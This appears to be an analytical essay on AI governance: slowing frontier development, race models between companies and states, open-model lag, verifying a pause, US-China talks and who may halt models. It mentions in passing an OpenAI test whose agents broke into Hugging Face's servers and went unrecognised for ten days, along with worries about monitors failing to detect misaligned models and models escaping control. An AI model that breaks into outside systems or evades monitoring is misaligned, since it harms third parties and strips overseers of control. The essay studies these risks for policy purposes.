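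### Stopping altogether, or learning by going on

Some people conclude that development should stop until somebody has shown that control is possible. MIRI supports a coordinated halt, and the example gives that position some force. If the work grew by 25% with each doubling, the twentieth doubling alone would take about 29 years, which few people would call pacing rather than a halt. A developer that followed the staged approach honestly might therefore end up halting too, after taking risks on the way.

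It is unclear how anyone could meet this condition, because developers cannot demonstrate control over a stronger model that they may not build. They could study existing models and look for a theory that predicts how stronger ones will behave, but Pachocki doubts that people will find one soon without more powerful AI. A halt might therefore last indefinitely. MIRI would probably accept this, since it writes that many experts expect a rogue superintelligence to destroy every nation unless there are breakthroughs. Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from an alignment failure at 1 to 2%, and thought that the powers needed to enforce a global pause were the greater danger. Much of their disagreement about stopping comes from their different views of these risks.

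The opposite conclusion is that people learn to control AI only by continuing to build it. The history of the field and Astra both give this some support. OpenAI drew on what went wrong with its earlier models, and appears to have produced one that respects boundaries better. But the step from Sol to Astra also made misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI says that if future generations bring similar losses, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors. Developers would then learn less about control from building further models, because they can't learn from mistakes they don't notice, and the argument for stopping would be much harder to answer.

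## Rival developers, open models and China

A developer that slowed down enough to control every model it built would still share the internet with other developers' models. If a rival reached the same capabilities six months later, with weaker monitoring and an untested off switch, the careful company would have protected people for only six months, unless it had found better methods of control and the rival had adopted them. When another developer's agents attack, even a careful company can only defend itself, as Hugging Face had to in July. De facto control over frontier models in general depends on the least careful developer near the frontier and on everyone who runs published weights.

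### Why each company keeps going

Researchers study this problem with simple games. In a game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, two companies choose each round whether to develop AI safely or unsafely. The table shows a company's payoff for the round.

| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Company develops safely | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company develops unsafely | 2.4 | 2.0 |

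A company earns 1.4 more per round from unsafe development, whatever its rival does, but a company that has often chosen it may lose everything it earned at the end of the game. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a company that always develops unsafely has a 55% chance of this loss, and leave out the prize for winning the race. Two careful companies would each get 1.0 per round. But either could expect 1.08 by developing unsafely while its rival stayed careful, so each still has a reason to develop unsafely, and both end up with an expected 0.9.

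In this game, a company that cuts corners ruins only itself. A frontier model that nobody could control might also ruin its developer's rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this shared risk doesn't make developers more careful. If a catastrophe harms every player equally, the harm appears on both sides when a player compares racing with waiting, and cancels out.

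### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about states. Most of them work at KU Leuven or the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their preprint has not been through peer review. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. If a pausing state wins, there is none. The model has four parameters:

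- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser gains as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gains nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or a sprint decides who wins.

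A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own level of safety and *r* its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. The table shows how high *C* must be for each, calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

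| World | Two equal states | A leader and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust: both would pause, but only if each expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The range for Trust is wide because a pause achieves much less when the other state keeps racing. Pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 12% to zero if an equal rival has also paused, but only from 15% to 12% if the rival is racing. In the second case, the harm both states would suffer in a catastrophe has almost no effect on the decision to pause, much as *Strategic Preemption* predicts, so a state would pause alone only if it feared catastrophe enormously.

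Several changes can move states from one world to another. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, and doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. Greater fear of losing control also makes a pause easier to sustain. A wider gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, because the laggard's best chance of winning is to sprint while the leader waits. In the example, sprinting then raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%.

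Roussel and colleagues present their model as a case for a moratorium, but it fits slow, careful development better. When both states pause in the model, one of them still eventually wins the full prize. A lasting ban would remove that prize, so states would be less willing to accept one than they are to pause in the model. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and choose only once.

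They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, and cite opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes governments have since set up. Most of this evidence predates the current US administration, which takes a different view of the risk.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

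The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that some outside services run the open models badly, which may make their results on the private tests look worse than they should. It is uncertain whether the same correction applies to Epoch's figure, but if it does, the lag would be up to eight months.

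A lag in months can also mislead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4, which had been released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60. The lag measures how long the open model took to match GPT-5.4, not how long it would need to match the best closed model.

None of these figures measures China's lag directly. It has probably been similar to the lag of open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. That may change, since China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). Outsiders would then know less about how far behind China was.

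With these caveats, one can estimate how long a developer could slow down alone before others caught up. If the leader works at a fraction *v* of its rivals' speed, they draw level after

lag / (1 − *v*)

| Leader's speed compared with its rivals' | 4-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 32 months |

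A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but in every row the leader gives up the same amount of progress, its whole lead, by the time its rivals catch up. So one developer's slowdown can delay a dangerous capability by at most its rivals' lag, which is four to eight months here, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's six-week delay fits easily within that lag, but repeated waits would not. If each 60-day wait set a company back the full 60 days, two of them would use up a four-month lead.

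A single American company has even less time, because its closed American competitors are probably nearer than the open models. The American companies could use the open models' whole lag only if they all slowed down together. That lag might grow during a slowdown, because followers train partly on stronger models' answers and would have fewer new ones to copy, though it is hard to say by how much.

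A company that slows down also risks losing customers. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. US firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models.

The lag also limits how long safeguards on a particular capability are useful. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to selected customers. If open models follow four to eight months behind, one with similar general ability will appear between January and May 2027, and anyone who downloads it will be able to remove its restrictions. Even a short lead is useful if defenders repair their systems before then.

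### Why a later pause is harder to enforce

A pause agreement holds only if the other parties can catch a party that cheats before it reaches the dangerous level. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond.

In the example used earlier for control work, critical capability was four doublings away and each doubling took four months. If countries paused at that point, a country that cheated and worked at full speed would need 16 months to get there. If they paused after three of the doublings, it would need only four. An inspectorate that took six months to discover a secret project and get governments to act could enforce the first pause but not the second. The problem is worse for AI than it was for uranium, because a stronger model helps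 to build the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help a country to enrich more. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the last would take two weeks.

This is a good argument for pausing early, though a secret project would be slower than an open one. It would have fewer chips than a leading company and could not recruit openly, so four months of open work might take it years. The worry applies mostly to states that could hide a very large data centre. An early pause is also easier to enforce, but governments may not agree to one until the danger is obvious.

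### The closing window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they want to. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but he points out that slowing development would require largely the same government mechanisms as stopping it.

In the scheme he considers, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onward, restrict research that would make training more efficient, and let other states verify their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

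Barnett lists 15 developments that would undermine such a scheme. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, including lobbying by AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, and five would be almost impossible to reverse. Two of those five, better algorithms and a new kind of AI, would make dangerous models cheaper to build. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help.

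Better algorithms could quickly make a limit on computing ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years, and at the highest it would fit on a single chip. The highest rate seems very unlikely to last for three years, but even the lowest would force governments to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller groups of chips.

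Preventing a dangerous model is much easier than restraining it once it exists. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a handful. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to a rival. Governments that paused too late therefore couldn't reliably make up the lost time by agreeing to destroy their newest models.

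Barnett assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of such models includes those that can substantially help to develop a dangerous one, and Claude was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August. One could reasonably argue that part of the window has closed by his own standard. He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he concludes that governments should act early.

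The measures he recommends for now are modest enough that a government that doubts the danger could adopt most of them without committing itself to slow AI development. New chips would have to report their location to work, and small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips. Governments would limit the spread of chipmaking equipment and require companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware.

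### What one country can check about another

Chips are the easiest thing to check because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. Barnett expects that satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records could reveal some undeclared facilities. Smuggled chips and those in secret military sites are harder to find.

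Inspectors could probably verify large training runs if they had access to the data centres. Hardware that reports what the chips are doing might distinguish training a model from running one, but it exists only as prototypes, and a state would have strong reasons to tamper with it. If inspectors did not trust the hardware, the state could instead switch off the chips and let a rival confirm this, but that would also stop the chips' useful work. Barnett notes that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect, and companies continue to publish research on how to train models this way.

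Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei takes the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as the model for an international limit on the rate of recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. He recalls that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance.

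He seems right about this. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own records, had to have Claude rate thousands of tasks to estimate how much of its research Claude was leading. Embedded evaluators might check such an estimate inside an American company, but China and the United States are unlikely to let in each other's evaluators. Countries could instead limit chips and large training runs, which would slow self-improvement indirectly. These limits would become less effective as algorithms improved.

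*Strategic Preemption* finds that better verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable, presumably because a country that can see that its rival is about to win has a strong reason to do something drastic.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants pacing to preserve the US lead. Sinha reports that Amodei would give American companies an antitrust waiver so they could agree on limits. He would also tighten chip controls, improve lab security, and act against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. He describes four possible levels of agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is the speed limit, and the highest is a full pause.

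The plan makes sense if China will not slow down voluntarily, because a lead of four to eight months is too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls, and should not waste it.

Sinha calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document", after the world in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. He says this world ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas partly support him. A state level with its rival joins a pause once it rates the harm from losing control at 1.6, but a laggard as far behind as the one in the example joins only at 3.6. Chip controls that widen the lead would therefore make China less willing to join. They could also make its refusal matter less, because with a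 lead two and a half times as large as in the example, a laggard that sprinted while the leader paused would win only about 3% of the time. It is doubtful that chip controls can produce such a lead. If they can't, the plan may make an agreement harder to reach while leaving it necessary.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US should threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both countries. For this to work, China would have to believe that the economic pressure would ease once it agreed.

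Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, criticises the Trump administration for leaving regulation to the companies. Her two main worries in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?* are that terrorists or hostile states could use AI to attack power grids or create deadly pathogens, and that swarms of agents could act without their makers' knowledge. China faces both dangers too, which gives the two countries something to bargain over. A negotiated freeze, like the full pause at the top of Amodei's four levels, would be easier to verify than a speed limit, because any large training run would break it. But it would leave China behind for as long as it lasted, and by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, China would resist that.

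### Washington, Beijing and the dialogue

President Trump opposes slowing down. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the US is ahead of China, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the race model, this belief corresponds to a winner's advantage of 1, the value at which a pause is hardest to sustain.

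Trump doesn't deny that there are risks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.) Others in Washington disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to urgently pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

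China has objected mainly to how American companies talk about it. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Beijing has also complained of a "Cold War playbook". A proposal to slow down together can easily look to China like an attempt to keep it behind when the other party is cutting off its chips. This does not mean that China rejects controls. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

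The two governments had agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI". In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of this requires either country to slow down. A warning channel might still have helped in a case like the Hugging Face attack if the victim had been Chinese and had mistaken OpenAI's agents for an American cyberattack. But the warning would have come late, because OpenAI took ten days to recognise its own agents.

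The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that they also agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower written commitment that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, so a treaty with data-centre inspections could take far longer than the time most supporters of pacing think is left.

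Meanwhile, the dispute over chips has got worse. Three days before the meeting, the US announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the US. China threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that the US could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

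At the start of December, the United States and China had a dialogue and plans for a warning channel, but neither had accepted a limit on its AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

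## Who should hold the control

If companies or governments manage to slow development, a few people will decide when the strongest models advance and who may use them in the meantime. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test whose agents broke into its servers, and most people would have no say in the next one either. A developer can claim some authority over its model because it built the model and knows it best, but letting the developer alone decide how much risk other people should bear is much harder to justify.

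### Developers, supervisors and governments

The other candidates are governments and outside supervisors with the power to stop work.

| | Information | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything it records | Weak, because it pays for any delay | Seconds to minutes |
| Outside supervisor | Nearly as much, with full access | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss them | Hours, if someone is on duty |
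| Government | Mostly what others report | Independent of the company, but with interests of its own | Hours to months, depending on the law |

Developers have a lot to lose by stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company needs revenue from new models to pay for commitments that large.

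Governments have the best claim to decide for the public, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. How fast they can act depends on which law they use. In June, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models. The process would probably be slower under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack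 or its own escape from control.

Such narrow conditions make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But the July agents broke into Hugging Face in about three days, so an evaluator could have met the 72-hour deadline and still reported the attack after it was over. The draft also covers only a model's release or use, while Amodei's principles of 30 November would let the authorities block training too.

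A country could give all three the power to say no. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, every station has its turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would refuse a dangerous training run 60% of the time, a supervisor 50% and a government 30%. If any of them can stop it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 86%

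If the developer, the supervisor and the government can each block a run, and each wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs, about 14% of safe runs will not go ahead. This figure assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the supervisor and the government both rely on the developer's test results, one bad test can mislead all three.

### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each consequential decision to have a named owner and a record written before anyone acts on the decision. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the decision-maker but not the people who objected, so that a junior employee can object safely.

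The record would also cover early decisions that look unimportant, such as which incidents to class as minor. OpenAI's response to the alarm of 27 June was one such decision. The people who led the response a week later might have learned about the agents' message board from a written record of the advice to let the test continue, but only if somebody had recognised at the time that the advice was important.

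The scheme can easily become a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that "the name is decoration" if the record can't lead to a correction or a penalty. A company might also record an objection only after making its decision, when the objection can no longer change it.

Too much blame also causes problems. Surgeons can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager who expects punishment for any accident may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge a decision by what the person knew, not by how it turned out. This matters for decisions to stop, because people can see the delay a stop causes but not the accident it prevented.

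They would also give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than it needs, and an expiry date. In a survey for a company that sells control tools, which they treat as rough, 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this too.)

### A supervisor who can stop work

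Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators, who can currently only issue warnings, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions. A short, published list would name these actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment.

All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The person with the power to order an emergency stop would not report to the chief executive. The stop would be short, only the independent body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record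 decisions not to act.

A company could agree to all this and still leave the supervisor powerless. It might rename its evaluators "supervisors", add exceptions until their access no longer covers the important parts, or write the list of actions so that nothing ever triggers a stop. It could also keep the right to choose the supervisors and end their contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen signed off on its books. The regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

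The proposal is to start with a contract, because a law would take longer. Its proponents admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, since a company facing a stop on years of work can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. The stops would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed, so that no company would be bound alone.

Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that he would rather have a body that the industry sponsors and runs, like FINRA in US finance. He doubts that government regulators know enough to do the job. An industry body would know more, but FINRA works under a government regulator, and without one the largest AI companies could supervise themselves and their smaller competitors. An industry body would also raise antitrust questions, with or without a government regulator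 above it.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Smaller developers say that an agreed slowdown would keep the current market leaders ahead. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy", because it would favour the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, advised being sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its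 market position.

Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argued that once powerful incumbents lock up a market, smaller companies can no longer win customers with a better product and can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

These companies have a commercial interest in what they say, but arithmetic supports them. If every developer works at half speed, Bellamy's institute needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leaders' current level. The gap in capability stays the same, and the leaders can sell the better product for twice as long.

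The leaders might profit in other ways. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't come close to using everything advanced models can do, so selling existing models earns more than spending billions to train new ones. This gives the leaders a financial motive to favor slower development, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Bedoya's argument would hold even if Amodei and Altman were sincere.

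His argument is strongest against a freeze that binds everyone. If only the leaders had to wait, smaller companies could keep improving their models and would have a better chance of catching up than they have now.

### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July, but that most of it took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders endorsed it.

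The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to each company deciding for itself to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

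To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed with each other, rather than just voicing similar opinions in public. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but none of the public replies in September set a speed or a date. OpenAI and Google released new models in November, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers have already lost much. A written agreement on waiting periods would give the plaintiffs a much stronger case.

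The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that SpaceXAI had tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to split off the claims. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

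The same companies also face a suit for going too fast. In November, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop them and Meta from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the nonprofits won, a judge would have the power to stop the companies, but would have no technical staff and would see only the evidence the two sides chose to present.

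### An exemption, guidance or public rules

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in September to include an antitrust exemption for AI in the defense bill.

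Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Antitrust experts likewise pointed to an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

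Agreeing to slow down is legally quite different from talking about safety, though. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts what should happen if competitors agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. That argument is uncomfortably close to the case for a private slowdown. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't name them, so their answers are weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers think in general.

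A letter from the Justice Department would not bind private plaintiffs, so consumers could still sue over a slowdown the department had approved. An exemption would protect the companies better, but it would also let them decide among themselves how fast everyone's products improve. This is a good reason to let companies exchange safety information but leave any speed limit to the law. One of the Chamber's experts would permit that arrangement, and it is consistent with the plaintiffs' position.

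Public rules can favour the leaders too, particularly when the leaders draft them. Aidan Gomez, another of Cohere's co-founders, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies must not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's draft bill has no waiver, but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* notes that the laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries. A common fund would fix that fault. Congress can also rewrite the draft in public, which nobody can do with a private agreement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

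### Limits that bind only the leaders

A law could exempt smaller companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to companies above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research. A limit based on the computing power used to train a model covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper. It can also miss strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but almost certainly fell below the proposed compute limit. Anthropic's framework, the basis for its draft bill, combines the two approaches. According to Baker Botts, it covers companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

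Slowing only the leaders answers much of the entrenchment objection. If they slowed to half speed and no one else did, Bellamy's institute would catch up with them in twelve months. If everyone slowed to half speed, the institute would need those twelve months just to reach today's frontier. Small companies would also avoid the fixed costs of oversight, which large ones can afford more easily.

A spending threshold leaves a safety gap, because a company that spends too little to fall under the rules could still build a dangerous model, especially by training it on a stronger model's answers. The law could add a second trigger that covers any developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities in testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 that dangerous properties were too poorly understood to serve as triggers. That is less true of hacking now, since testers can count how many well-defended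 networks a model breaks into, but it may still be true of deception.

### Concentrated power and dispersed models

Whoever controls a very capable model also has power over people who don't have one. A company or government that alone had models able to break into most networks and do most research could use them against competitors, opponents or voters. A slowdown that kept such models in a few hands would make this easier. A private agreement would leave the power with the companies, but giving it to a government isn't obviously safer. Truthout quotes President Trump as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would not protect people from a president who wanted to misuse the models.

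One response is to publish the weights so that nobody can monopolise a model or cut off access to it, but then nobody can stop the model either. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor would have no company to be embedded in. They compare the developer to a carmaker that cannot recall its cars, and argue that such a carmaker was not in control even when it sold them.

Publishing a model also spreads power less evenly than it seems to. A government with 100,000 chips and a university with eight could download the same model, but the government could run about 12,500 times as many copies. The university would benefit from being able to study the model without anyone's permission, but it could hardly act as a counterweight to the government.

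Publishing a model's weights and keeping them private may both be irreversible. A developer can't take back published weights, and a group that controlled very capable AI might use it to stay in control permanently. People who most fear accidents and terrorists will want to keep the weights private, while those who most fear governments and large companies will want to publish them. For a model that can break into well-defended networks, the case for keeping the weights private seems stronger, because a single malicious user could do great damage and whoever keeps the weights can still be held accountable. For weaker models, publishing reduces safety much less.

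Several parties can share authority over a model without each having a copy of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Rome's tribunes, who could block government actions but not govern, and nuclear missile launches, which take two officers with two keys. Similarly, a developer, a supervisor and a government agency might each be able to halt a model for a short time, while restarting it or using it for something especially consequential would require more than one of them to agree. Someone who can only halt a model can't use it to spy on opponents. The rule would have to cover a company's internal use of its models, since the company could otherwise gain power by using a model it never sought permission to release.

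Officials could still abuse a veto by holding up a model until its developer did them an unrelated favour. The developer might give in if each week of delay was expensive. Requiring officials to give written reasons and allowing developers to appeal would help, provided that appeals took days rather than months.
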